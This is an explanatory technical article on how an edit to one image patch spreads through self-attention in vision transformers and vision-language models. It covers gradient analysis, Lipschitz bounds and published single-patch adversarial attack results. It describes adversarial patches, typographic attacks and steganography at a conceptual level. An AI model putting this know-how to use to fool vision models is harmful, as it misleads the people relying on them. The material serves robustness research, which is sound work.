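# How a change to one image patch spreads through self-attention and shifts what a vision-language model sees

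## How a vision transformer turns patches into what a language model receives

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces either more text or a score for how well the two match. Its vision encoder processes the image, and in most current models this encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts the image into small squares called patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly mixes these lists with one another. A change to the pixels of one patch can therefore alter what the encoder computes for all the others. People often conflate three claims about such a change: that it spreads, that it greatly shifts the model's overall representation of the image, and that someone could use it to deliver a hidden message of their choosing. All three depend on how the mixing works and on which of the encoder's outputs reach the language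 model.

### From pixels to tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network developed for text, to images with as few changes as they could. A 224×224-pixel colour image split into 16×16-pixel patches forms a 14×14 grid of 196 patches, each with 16×16×3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies each patch's values by the same learned matrix $E$ to get a vector of fixed length $D$, called the patch token. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three published sizes, $D$ also happens to be 768; it is 1,024 in ViT-Large and 1,280 in ViT-Huge. The vector is still called a patch token in later layers, although its contents change at each one.

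The matrix transforms every patch in the same way, so the resulting token doesn't encode where the patch was in the image. The network therefore adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the effect of these embeddings by fitting a linear classifier on five labelled examples per class. Accuracy was about 61% without position embeddings and 64% with them, and the kind of embedding made almost no difference.

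The network also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the head of the sequence. It starts out as a learned constant, identical for every image, so whatever it holds about this image at the end has come from the patches. The encoder's input is then a sequence of 197 tokens:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

### What one layer does

ViT-Base has 12 layers, ViT-Large 24 and ViT-Huge 32. Each layer consists of a self-attention block (MSA below) and a small feed-forward network (MLP):

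$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$
$$z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation. For each token separately, it subtracts the mean of the token's $D$ components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The terms added at the end of the equations are residual connections. Each block computes an update and adds it to the token, so the earlier contents stay in the sum.

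Inside the attention block, three learned matrices turn every normalised token into three shorter vectors. The query determines which other tokens this one will draw on, the key is what queries match against, and the value is the content that the token passes on. For tokens $i$ and $j$,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

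where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share that token $j$'s value has in token $i$'s output. The weights in each row are positive and sum to 1, so if token $i$ drew on all 197 tokens equally, each would get about half a percent. A single run of this computation is a head. ViT-Base runs 12 heads side by side in every layer, each with its own matrices and with vectors of length 64, then joins the outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. The same patch can have a large weight in one head and next to none in another.

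The patch projection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network each process one token at a time, and only attention moves information between tokens. A change inside one patch therefore starts as a change to one of the 197 tokens. In this original design, it can spread to all the others in the first layer, because attention there connects every pair of tokens.

There is good evidence that trained models use those long connections. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance between a query patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention, on 128 images. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to most of the image, while others attended mostly to patches near the query. The distance grew with depth, and most heads in the second half of the network attended widely. This is only weak evidence about the influence of any single patch, because each patch receives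 very little weight when a head attends to the whole image.

### Summing up an image in one vector

Many applications need a global representation, one vector for the whole image, and usually get it in one of three ways. The original ViT normalises the class token from the last layer and uses it as this vector.

Mean pooling drops the class token and averages the patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first got very poor results with it, which they traced to the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, it worked about as well as the class token. Mean pooling is still used. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026), a project on encoders for robots, takes the averaged patch tokens of a ViT-Base as its baseline description of an image.

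With attention pooling, a learned query attends to the final patch tokens, and the weighted sum of their values becomes the summary. SigLIP 2, a widely used image-text encoder from Google, uses this kind of pooling head. *Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* (2026) applied the head's value and output projections to each patch token separately, producing one vector per patch instead of the usual one per image.

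Averaging fixes each patch token's direct share of the pooled output at 1/196, whatever the patch contains. With a class token or attention pooling, the share depends on the image, so a patch with unusual content can get a larger one. A change to one patch can also affect the output indirectly, because the other 195 patch tokens may have changed by the last layer.

### What the language model receives

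CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces one vector, and CLIP scores an image and a caption by the angle between their vectors. To classify a photograph, a user compares its vector with those of several captions and picks the closest. CLIP has no language model that writes answers. The image encoder's entire output is the global representation, and a patch matters only to the extent that it changes that vector.

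Models that answer questions about images usually work differently. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses the grid of patch tokens from a CLIP encoder rather than a pooled vector. It multiplies each token by a learned matrix so that it has the same length as the language model's word vectors. In a common LLaVA set-up described in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), 576 patches become 576 visual tokens, which come before the text tokens in a single sequence.

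*BLIP-2* (2023) falls between the two. It places a small transformer, the Q-Former, between the image encoder and the language model. The Q-Former's learned queries read the patch tokens through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. The language model receives only these queries' outputs, which amount to 32 tokens in the set-up that *Video-Teller* (2023) summarises. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the general approach as a frozen encoder and a frozen language model with a trainable bridge between them. To tune the model for question answering, *BLIP-2* unfreezes the image encoder. It also feeds the question into the Q-Former to guide its attention towards the relevant regions, so a patch's influence can vary with the question.

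In a model of LLaVA's type, a change to one image patch can reach the language model through any of the 576 visual tokens, even though there is no summary vector to carry it. The tokens come from an encoder with 24 layers, and LLaVA's developers tried taking them both before and after the last layer, so at least 23 rounds of attention have already mixed them. The token for the top left corner, for example, contains information from that corner plus whatever attention has brought in from elsewhere. A few patch tokens, called high-norm tokens, may hold mostly global information, and some encoders have extra tokens called registers to hold that information instead.

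### Current model families

The models of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep LLaVA's pattern but merge neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a two-layer network compresses each 2×2 block of patch features into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *GroundAnything* (2026), which reuses the encoder of Moonshot's Kimi K3, also merges 2×2 blocks, turning up to 4,096 patches into 1,024 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 averages more heavily, reducing a 64×64 grid of patches to 16×16, or 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Gemma 4 pools 3×3 blocks, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives five possible caps on the number of tokens, between 70 and 1,120. All these models pool locally, which leaves a coarser grid rather than a single vector.

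Preprocessing also changes how much of the original image each patch covers, so an edit that exactly fits one patch in one model will often overlap many patches in another. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a fixed input size of 896×896 pixels, so a 224×224 image is enlarged fourfold in each direction before the encoder divides it into patches. A 16×16 square of the original then measures 64×64 pixels and touches at least 25 of Gemma 3's 14-pixel patches.

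Besides the main visual input, Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, a technique its developers adapted from DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that these extra features have the same grid and token count as the main ones but differ in encoder depth and in the network that merges them. IBM's Granite models do something similar. A local change to the image should therefore reach Qwen3-VL's language model in several versions, some after fewer rounds of mixing than others.

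Full attention requires computation that grows with the square of the number of patches, so to handle large images, some encoders restrict attention in most of their layers to small windows, which limits how fast a change can spread. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder of 32 layers in which only the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd use full attention. In the other 28, a patch can exchange information only with patches in its own window, which is at most 8×8 patches. *A Distributed Framework for Privacy-Enhanced Vision Transformers on the Edge* (2025) describes an encoder with the same layout, where information crosses between windows only in the full-attention layers and the windowed layers account for about 85% of the computation.

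Qwen2.5-VL divides the 224×224 image into 256 patches of 14×14 pixels, grouped into four windows of 64. For seven layers, a change to one patch stays within its window. The eighth layer uses global attention and spreads the change to all 256 patches. The last of the 24 remaining layers is also global, so every token leaves the encoder right after attention across the whole image. For a still picture, windows delay the spread and probably weaken it, but do not stop it.

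For video, *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder computes attention separately for each group of frames. Attention between groups is exactly zero in all 32 layers, including the four global ones, so a change in one group can affect how the others are represented only inside the language model.

In Xiaomi's encoder, described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), 24 of the 28 layers use a window that slides with each patch and reaches 64 tokens to either side. These layers alternate between reading the grid row by row and column by column. On a 14×14 grid, one row-wise and one column-wise layer are enough to connect any patch with any other; larger images need more layers, or one of the four global ones. The best design is still an open question. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*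 (2026) trained nine models with Qwen2.5-VL's pattern of 4 full and 28 local layers to compare different kinds of local attention. Qwen's developers moved to the SigLIP 2 architecture for Qwen3-VL, and their description of that encoder mentions no windowed layers.

Patch tokens usually reach the language model already mixed. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a recent model, is an exception because it has no vision encoder. It multiplies each square of 48×48 pixels by a single matrix, adds position information, and passes the result to the language model. A change to one square therefore changes only one token in the language model's input, and it spreads to other tokens only in the language model's attention layers.

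### Four ways to modify an image

Experiments on these systems alter images in quite different ways, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

An adversarial patch is a region whose pixels an attacker has optimised to cause an error, typically by using the model's gradients. The attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged and usually accepts that the region looks garish. This modification is the most direct test of how a change spreads from a few image patches.

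Optimisation can also produce a faint change over the whole image. Every pixel may change, but only by a few of its 255 brightness steps, and a person sees nothing odd. The change alters all 196 patch tokens before the first attention layer runs. The attack can therefore succeed without any spreading between patches, so its success is poor evidence about what one patch can do.

A typographic attack misleads the model with written words, and needs no optimisation or access to the model. For example, if someone sticks a label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model may identify the apple as an iPod. The attack relies on the encoder's learned ability to read. The words can be in plain view, or so small or pale that people miss them.

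Steganography encodes bits in an image according to a fixed scheme. For instance, it can store them in the last binary digit of each colour value, which changes the value by at most one step. A program written for the scheme recovers the message exactly. Ordinary training does not reward a vision encoder for learning such a scheme, and resizing the image, as Gemma 3 does with its inputs, will generally scramble the last digits before the encoder receives them. The fact that a file contains a message is therefore not evidence that a vision-language model can read it.

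## What the attention equations say about a change to one patch

An edit to one patch changes a single token entering the first attention layer. The attention formula determines how much of that change reaches every other token, which takes only a few lines of calculus to work out. The patch influences other tokens through the content it passes on and the amount of attention it gets. Both effects are tiny for small edits, but the second can grow very quickly when the edit is large.

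### Three routes out of the edited token

Let $x_j$ be the edited patch's token after layer normalisation, and suppose the edit adds a vector $\varepsilon$ to it. Write $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for the query, key and value matrices. The softmax, which is the exponential part of the attention formula, takes a score called a logit,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}},$$

and converts it into the attention weight $A_{ij}$.

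Now take any other token $i$, for example the class token. Its query stays the same, because it depends only on $x_i$. The edited patch's value changes by $W_V\varepsilon$ and its key by $W_K\varepsilon$, and the new key changes the logit by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot W_K\varepsilon}{\sqrt{D_h}}.$$

No other logit in row $i$ changes. All the weights do, however, because they have to sum to 1: whatever token $j$ gains, the others lose in proportion to what they had. Differentiating the softmax gives

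$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij}), \qquad \frac{\partial A_{im}}{\partial s_{ij}} = -A_{ij}A_{im} \;\text{ for } m \neq j.$$

Multiplying each change in weight by the matching value and adding everything up gives $A_{ij}(v_j - o_i)\,\Delta s_{ij}$, since $o_i$ is the weighted mean of the values. To first order in $\varepsilon$, the output at token $i$ therefore moves by

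$$\Delta o_i \approx \underbrace{A_{ij}\,W_V\varepsilon}_{\text{value route}} \;+\; \underbrace{A_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\,\Delta s_{ij}}_{\text{key route}}.$$

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) gives the general version of this formula, in which every token can change at once.

The value route carries the patch's new content to each receiving token at the old attention weight. It pushes every token in the same direction, $W_V\varepsilon$, by different amounts. The key route changes how much attention the patch gets, which pushes token $i$ towards or away from the patch's original content, relative to the average that token $i$ was receiving. If the patch's value is close to that average, as it might be for one patch of a clear sky, extra attention changes almost nothing. The direction of the attention change also depends on the receiving token's query, so the same edit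 can raise the patch's weight at one token and lower it at another.

Both terms contain the factor $A_{ij}$, so a small edit to a patch that gets little attention has little effect on the other tokens through either one. If the encoder blocks attention between two tokens, as Qwen2.5-VL's windowed layers do for patches in different windows, the weight is zero whatever the key, and an edit of any size to one token cannot affect the other in that layer.

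The general formula also has a query route, which acts only at the edited token itself:

$$\sum_m A_{jm}\,(v_m - o_j)\,\frac{W_Q\varepsilon \cdot k_m}{\sqrt{D_h}}.$$

With a new query, the edited token draws on different parts of the image. No other token uses this query, so the others notice nothing until the next layer. The size of the effect depends on how much the other tokens' values differ from one another, and not on how much attention anyone pays to the edited patch. The edited token can therefore change a good deal even when the rest of the image ignores it. (It also attends to itself, so the value and key routes contribute to its own output too.)

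When an encoder averages its patch tokens, the effect of a change to one patch through the value route depends on the total attention that patch receives, $\sum_i A_{ij}$. Each row of weights sums to 1, so this total averages 1 over all tokens, but for a single token it can range from 0 to the number of tokens. If pooling directly follows the attention layer, the value route changes the pooled vector by $W_V\varepsilon/196$ times this total, with the sum taken over the patch tokens only. A patch with ten times the usual total has ten times the usual influence, even though pooling weights all patches equally.

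All of this applies to one head. The contributions of a layer's different heads to a token can add up or cancel.

### A worked example with 197 tokens

Suppose that, in one head, the class token's query gives all 197 tokens the same logit. Each token then has a weight of 1/197, or 0.0051. If an edit raises one patch's logit by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone, its new weight is exactly

$$A' = \frac{A\,e^{\delta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{\delta}}.$$

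Raising the patch's score by 5 multiplies its term in the softmax by $e^5$, about 148. The other 196 terms still equal 1, so the new weight is 148/(148 + 196), or 0.43. The first-order formula gives 0.030, about one-fourteenth of the actual weight.

The shift in the head's output follows from these weights. Let $r$ be the average value of the other 196 tokens. Then

$$o' - o = A\,W_V\varepsilon + (A' - A)(v_j - r) + (A' - A)\,W_V\varepsilon.$$

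The first two terms are the value route and the key route. The third is the change in the patch's value multiplied by the change in its attention weight, which the first-order formula leaves out because it is a product of two small changes. For example, suppose the patch's old value lies 1 unit from $r$, with the unit of length defined by that distance, and the edit moves the value 1 more unit in the same direction. The class token's attention output in this head then shifts as follows.

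| Rise in logit | Weight, first-order estimate | Weight, exact | Shift by value route | Shift by key route | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.0051 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.0051 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.43 | 0.0051 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.94 | 0.0051 | 0.93 | 1.87 |

Without the key route, replacing the content of one patch moves the output by half a percent of the change in that content. If the new key also raises the logit by 5, the output moves 0.86 units, and about half of this comes from the third term. The two routes therefore have the most effect together, because the new key increases attention to the patch and the new value determines what that attention adds to the output.

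The first-order estimate fails because the slope $A(1 - A)$ changes as the patch gains attention weight. The slope is 0.005 when all weights are equal and 0.25 when the patch has half the weight, so a small increase in the logit raises the weight about fifty times as much in the second case. A gradient computed on the unedited image can therefore greatly understate the effect of a large edit through the patch's key. An attacker who takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time avoids this problem, because each new gradient reflects the current slope.

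By contrast, lowering a patch's logit matters only if the patch already receives a lot of attention. A patch with an attention weight of 0.0051 can lose at most 0.0051, so lowering its logit barely affects the class token.

If each of the 64 components of ViT-Base's queries and keys is about 1 in size, both vectors have a length of about 8 and their logit lies between about −8 and 8. For a key that starts perpendicular to the class token's query, raising the logit by 5 means turning the key until it is about 51 degrees from the query, and raising it by 8 means aligning the two. An attacker who controls a whole patch can choose 768 colour values, as many as the token has components, which leaves room to search for such a key within the limits of brightness.

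Trained models don't necessarily keep their vectors at this length. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues calculated how large a logit difference could get between tokens of typical length pointing in the most favourable direction, and found values in the hundreds. The calculation covers possible token vectors in text models, so it doesn't establish that any set of pixels produces such a token in an image encoder.

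Layer normalisation also limits how far an edit can push the token. Before applying the learned scale and shift, it gives every token of 768 components the same length, $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, so at that stage no edit can move the token by more than twice that length. A head's output is limited too, because it is a weighted average of values. If a patch receives all the attention, the output is simply that patch's value.

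A patch also has just one key per head, which is compared with every token's query. To raise the patch's weight at the class token, the key only has to match one query. To get a large weight at all 197 tokens, it has to align with a direction that their queries share, and the equations don't guarantee that one exists.

### What happens in the second layer

After the first layer, every token carries some of the change. Write $\varepsilon_m$ for the change in token $m$ at the entrance to the second attention layer. The general formula then applies in full:

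$$\Delta o_i \approx \sum_m A_{im}\left[W_V\varepsilon_m + (v_m - o_i)\,\frac{q_i \cdot W_K\varepsilon_m + W_Q\varepsilon_i \cdot k_m}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right].$$

The query route acts only at the edited patch in the first layer, but at every position after that. For example, the class token has now changed, so it may distribute its attention differently over the unedited patches.

A simplified network shows how a change spreads through the value route. Suppose all attention weights are equal and fixed, each layer adds the average of all 197 tokens to every token, and there is no normalisation or feed-forward network. An edit adds $\varepsilon$ to one patch token. After the first layer, every token, including the class token, has picked up $\varepsilon/197$. In the second layer, the class token keeps this change through the residual connection and receives another $\varepsilon/197$ directly from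 the original edit. It also receives $\varepsilon/197^2$ from the change each of the 197 tokens picked up in the first layer, which adds up to a third $\varepsilon/197$. The indirect influence in the second layer therefore equals the direct influence, although each token contributes very little to it.

In this network, the change in the class token after $L$ layers is $(2^L - 1)\,\varepsilon/197$, which for twelve layers is almost 21 times the original edit. But the averages that each layer adds also double the content that all tokens share. Although the edit reaches every token at once, its effect relative to this shared content levels off at 1/197, or about half a percent, of what it would be if every patch had received the edit.

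Attention in trained networks is uneven, so a few intermediate tokens can greatly increase how much of a patch's change reaches the class token. Suppose an intermediate token gives the edited patch a weight of 0.43 in the first layer, and the class token gives that intermediate token a weight of 0.43 in the second. About 0.19 of the change in content then reaches the class token by the value route, if the value matrices preserve its length, even if the class token's own weight on the edited patch is only 0.0051 in both layers. A map of the class token's attention in any one layer would miss this, because it shows which tokens the class token drew on, but earlier layers have already mixed content from all over the image into those tokens.

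The feed-forward network between the two attention layers can't carry the change to another token, but it can enlarge, shrink or rotate the change. If later value matrices map the change close to zero, little of it reaches the attention output, though the residual connection still keeps the earlier copy. The equations allow all of these outcomes, and the trained weights determine which ones occur.

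### Limits on the worst case

A function's Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive the function can be to changes in its input. It is the smallest number $K$ such that the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input. For attention, researchers usually measure the size of both changes by taking the square root of the summed squares over all tokens.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if tokens can be arbitrarily large. The proof sets one token to zero, so that its query gives all tokens the same logit, and then moves it slightly. Through the query route, the rate at which that token's output changes includes the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit if they can be arbitrarily far apart. That unbounded term describes a token's effect on its own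 output, so the theorem doesn't show that one patch can move all the others without limit. As Kim and colleagues point out, the problem also goes away when the inputs are bounded, and layer normalisation bounds them.

For tokens of length at most $R$, Castin and colleagues proved that the constant for one head with $n$ tokens is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert M\rVert^2 R^4(4n+1) + n}\,,$$

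where $M$ combines the query and key matrices and the double bars stand for the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With everything else fixed, this grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

The value route can produce a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If all 197 tokens attend equally to every token, each output moves by 1/197 of the change in the edited patch's value, and the Euclidean norm of the change across all outputs is $\sqrt{197}/197$, or 0.07 times the change in value. If all tokens attend only to the edited patch, each output moves by the full change, and the norm is $\sqrt{197}$, or 14 times the change in value. The effect of the same edit can therefore differ by a factor of about 200, depending on how much attention the patch receives.

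Castin and colleagues used such a case to show that no bound growing more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ can hold over the range of lengths found in practice. They took one token and $n - 1$ identical copies of another, chose the directions so that the copies attend to the single token, and changed only that token. The known worst case is therefore a change to a single token. By contrast, when all tokens are identical and the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, the constant is 1, and reaching it requires changing every token at once.

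Castin and colleagues computed the sensitivity of individual attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of *Alice in Wonderland* and news text, with lengths $n$ from 2 to 100 tokens. Sensitivity grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, slower than $\sqrt{n}$, for BERT and for a GPT-2 with random weights. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because the size of the token vectors varied with passage length. None of these were image models, so the growth rates may not hold for a ViT.

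The growth rate matters mainly for comparing encoders with different numbers of patches. Going from 196 patches to Gemma 3's 4,096 multiplies the $\sqrt{n}$ factor by 4.6, while a patch's share under equal attention drops from 0.005 to 0.0002. A finer grid therefore gives each patch less influence by default but raises the ceiling on that influence. The logit rise a patch needs to capture half of one token's attention grows with the logarithm of $n$, so it increases only from 5.3 to 8.3.

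The bound is too loose to be much use as a numerical limit. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues, 2026) reports an average token length of about 20 for a ViT. With $R = 20$, 197 tokens and both matrix norms set to 1, the bound is about 19,000 for an input change of length 1. But a head's output at each token is an average of values no longer than 20, so it can't move by more than 40, or about 560 in total over all tokens. The bound is therefore more than thirty times what is possible.

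A bound from 2025 does better by taking the actual attention weights into account. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that the sensitivity of one head at a given input $X$ is at most

$$\lVert W_V\rVert\left(\lVert P\rVert + 2\,\lVert X\rVert^2\,\lVert M\rVert\,\max_i \lVert J_i\rVert\right),$$

where $P$ is the full table of attention weights and $J_i$ contains the softmax derivatives for row $i$. The first term covers the value route, and the second covers the key and query routes together. Yudin and colleagues showed that $\lVert J_i\rVert$ is never above ½. It reaches ½ when two tokens have half the weight each, and it is small when the weights are nearly equal or when one token has almost everything. In the 197-token example it starts at 0.005, is 0.25 after a logit rise of 5, and falls back to 0.06 after a rise of 8.

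Once a patch receives nearly all the attention, further changes to its key have little effect, but changes to its content have more effect than before because they are passed on at almost full weight. If every token attends only to that patch, $\lVert P\rVert$ reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{n}$.

Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds on ViT-Large with 196 tokens and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and theirs was clearly tighter than earlier ones. In principle it can grow in proportion to $n$, faster than the $\sqrt{n}$ bound, but at this length the small softmax derivatives keep it lower. They also trained a ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with a penalty on large softmax derivatives. The penalty raised accuracy from 13.1% to 18.9% under an attack that could change every pixel by up to 4 brightness steps, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.1% to 88.8%. So the attention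 distribution had a modest effect on robustness in this test, which allowed changes to the whole image rather than to one patch. Some defences smooth the attention weights for similar reasons.

### From one layer to a whole encoder

A whole network is usually bounded by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its parts. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that a block with a residual connection contributes a factor of at most 1 plus the block's own constant. If each of ViT-Base's twelve attention blocks had a constant of 14, the product would be $15^{12}$, or about $10^{14}$, before counting the feed-forward networks.

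No edit could come close to this, as the value route shows. Suppose all 197 tokens give the edited patch their full attention in the first layer, so that each attention output changes by the same vector. The total change has grown fourteenfold, because there are now 197 copies of it. If every token enters the second layer with that same change, attention there averages equal changes and returns the same change, whatever its weights are. The second layer's value route therefore adds no new factor of 14. The worst case for one layer requires a change concentrated in a single token, and after the first layer the change is spread across all of them.

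Multiplying the layers' constants assumes that the change leaving each layer points in the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive, and that the tokens are arranged in the worst possible way every time. It also doesn't account for cancellation between heads or between layers. Luo and colleagues describe a related method, which adds up the bounds for all paths through a network with residual connections, and note that the result can be very loose because the number of paths grows so quickly.

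Such bounds can become very loose for a trained network. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) kept a provable limit on transformers' sensitivity throughout training. A language model of 145 million parameters with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of $10^{264}$, which is far too large to be a useful estimate of how much the model's output really changes.

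An average describes ordinary behaviour better than a maximum does. Odonnat and colleagues took pairs of inputs to a network component, divided the difference between the outputs by the difference between the inputs, and averaged this ratio over many pairs. In pretrained ViTs, attention had the highest average, ahead of the feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, which supports the idea that attention is the most sensitive part of the network. But they were studying which components to fine-tune, and their pairs were different images, which differ in nearly every patch. An edit to one patch leaves the rest of the input image unchanged, so its ratio could be higher or lower.

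Researchers can also measure a whole network's sensitivity at a particular image without multiplying anything. Yudin and colleagues did this for their CIFAR-100 models, using repeated gradient calculations to find the small change after the patch embedding that produced the strongest response in the rest of the network. The result is still a slope, so it holds only near that image. An adversarial patch replaces all the pixels in its region, and within one head, a logit rise of 5 is enough to make a slope off by a factor of fourteen. For edits of that size, the only way to learn the shift is to run the edited image through the network.

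## Single-patch experiments on image classifiers

In 2021 and 2022, three research groups replaced a single 16×16-pixel patch in 224×224 photographs, about 0.5% of each image, and counted how often a trained classifier then misclassified them. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. All three groups used white-box attacks, in which they computed how each pixel in the patch affected the classifier's output, then adjusted the pixels over hundreds or thousands of small steps to make the correct class less likely. In the main tests they did not try to hide the patch, which looks like coloured noise.

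For comparison, they attacked ResNets, a family of convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Each layer of a CNN combines only neighbouring positions, so a local change spreads gradually. In most tests, one optimised square fooled the ViTs more often than the ResNets.

### Random damage and optimised damage

Training methods can affect robustness as much as architecture does. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. One patch fooled it 51% of the time when training used one normalisation technique and 71% when it used two. For a fair comparison between architectures, they took two DeiTs, which are ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, and trained two ResNets of similar size with the same recipe. DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and classifies 79.9% of ordinary test images correctly,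 while its counterpart, ResNet50, has 25 million and reaches 78.8%.

Gu and colleagues then applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen patches. In a separate test, they optimised the patches to make the network misclassify the image. The fooling rate is the share of images that a network gets wrong after the change, counting only images that both networks got right before it.

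| Patches changed | ResNet50 fooled (%) | DeiT-small fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| All 196, natural corruption | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2 | 100 |

Natural corruption of four patches hardly affected DeiT-small or ResNet50. DeiT-small withstood natural corruption better than ResNet50 at every level, but one optimised patch fooled DeiT-small more often than severe corruption of the whole image did. The smaller pair, DeiT-tiny and ResNet18, showed the same pattern.

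Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Patch-Fool* that the ranking also depends on how the attacker distributes the change. When they let every pixel change by a quarter of one brightness step, DeiT-S (the same design as DeiT-small) still classified 53.7% of images correctly, against 35.0% for ResNet-50. They then limited the attack to about 250 of the image's 50,176 pixels but let those pixels take any value. When the pixels all had to be in one patch, DeiT-S classified 7.9% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 24.0%. When they could be anywhere in the image, DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50 again, with 3.6% against 0.2%.

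The strength of the change had a similar effect. With changes confined to one patch and capped at 8 brightness steps, DeiT-S kept 66.8% and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. The two were almost level at 64 steps. At 128 steps, DeiT-S kept 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%. Without a cap, DeiT-S kept 6.3% and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. This fits how softmax works, since a small rise in a patch's logit adds little attention and a large rise adds a great deal.

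The ranking for faint changes is less certain than these figures suggest. When Gu and colleagues capped the change to one patch at 8 steps, the ViT in their matched pair did slightly worse than the ResNet, with a fooling rate of 4.1% against 2.9%. The results may disagree because Fu and colleagues used the publicly released ResNets, which had a different training recipe. The gap for strong patches also depends on the models. In the largest pair that Fu and colleagues tested, a one-patch attack using the standard classification loss left DeiT-B and ResNet-152 with nearly the same accuracy, 22.1% and 22.6%.

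### Evidence that attention is responsible

Gu and colleagues attributed both of their results to attention. They used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into a map of how much each patch contributes. When naturally corrupted patches covered the main object, DeiT attended to them less and relied on the rest of the image. ResNet's feature maps stayed almost the same, which suggests that it processed the damaged areas like any others. An optimised patch instead drew DeiT's attention towards itself.

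The maps are only illustrations, but Gu and colleagues also computed gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the score of the correct class. The adversarial square covers 0.51% of the image and accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet50. The most influential pixel lay inside the square for 8.3% of the patches on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet50. Gradients measure the output's sensitivity, not attention weights. These figures also fall well short of a patch taking over completely, the case Gu and colleagues assumed in their equations. In their maps, most of DeiT's attention stayed on the object.

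The comparison of architectures is stronger evidence. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches like a ViT but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. One patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as one fooled ResNet50, so cutting the image into patches does not by itself create the extra weakness. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was as robust as the CNNs. LeViT, which combines convolutions with attention, fell in between. These networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of attention.

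Fu and colleagues added up the attention each patch received in the fifth layer, over all heads and tokens, and attacked the patch with the highest total. This worked only slightly better than attacking a random patch, leaving DeiT-B with 22.1% accuracy instead of 24.8%. Choosing the most influential location mattered more for ResNet-50, lowering accuracy from 31.6% to 24.0%. In a ViT, a patch that starts with little attention is therefore almost as useful to an attacker as one that starts with a lot, probably because the optimisation can raise its attention later.

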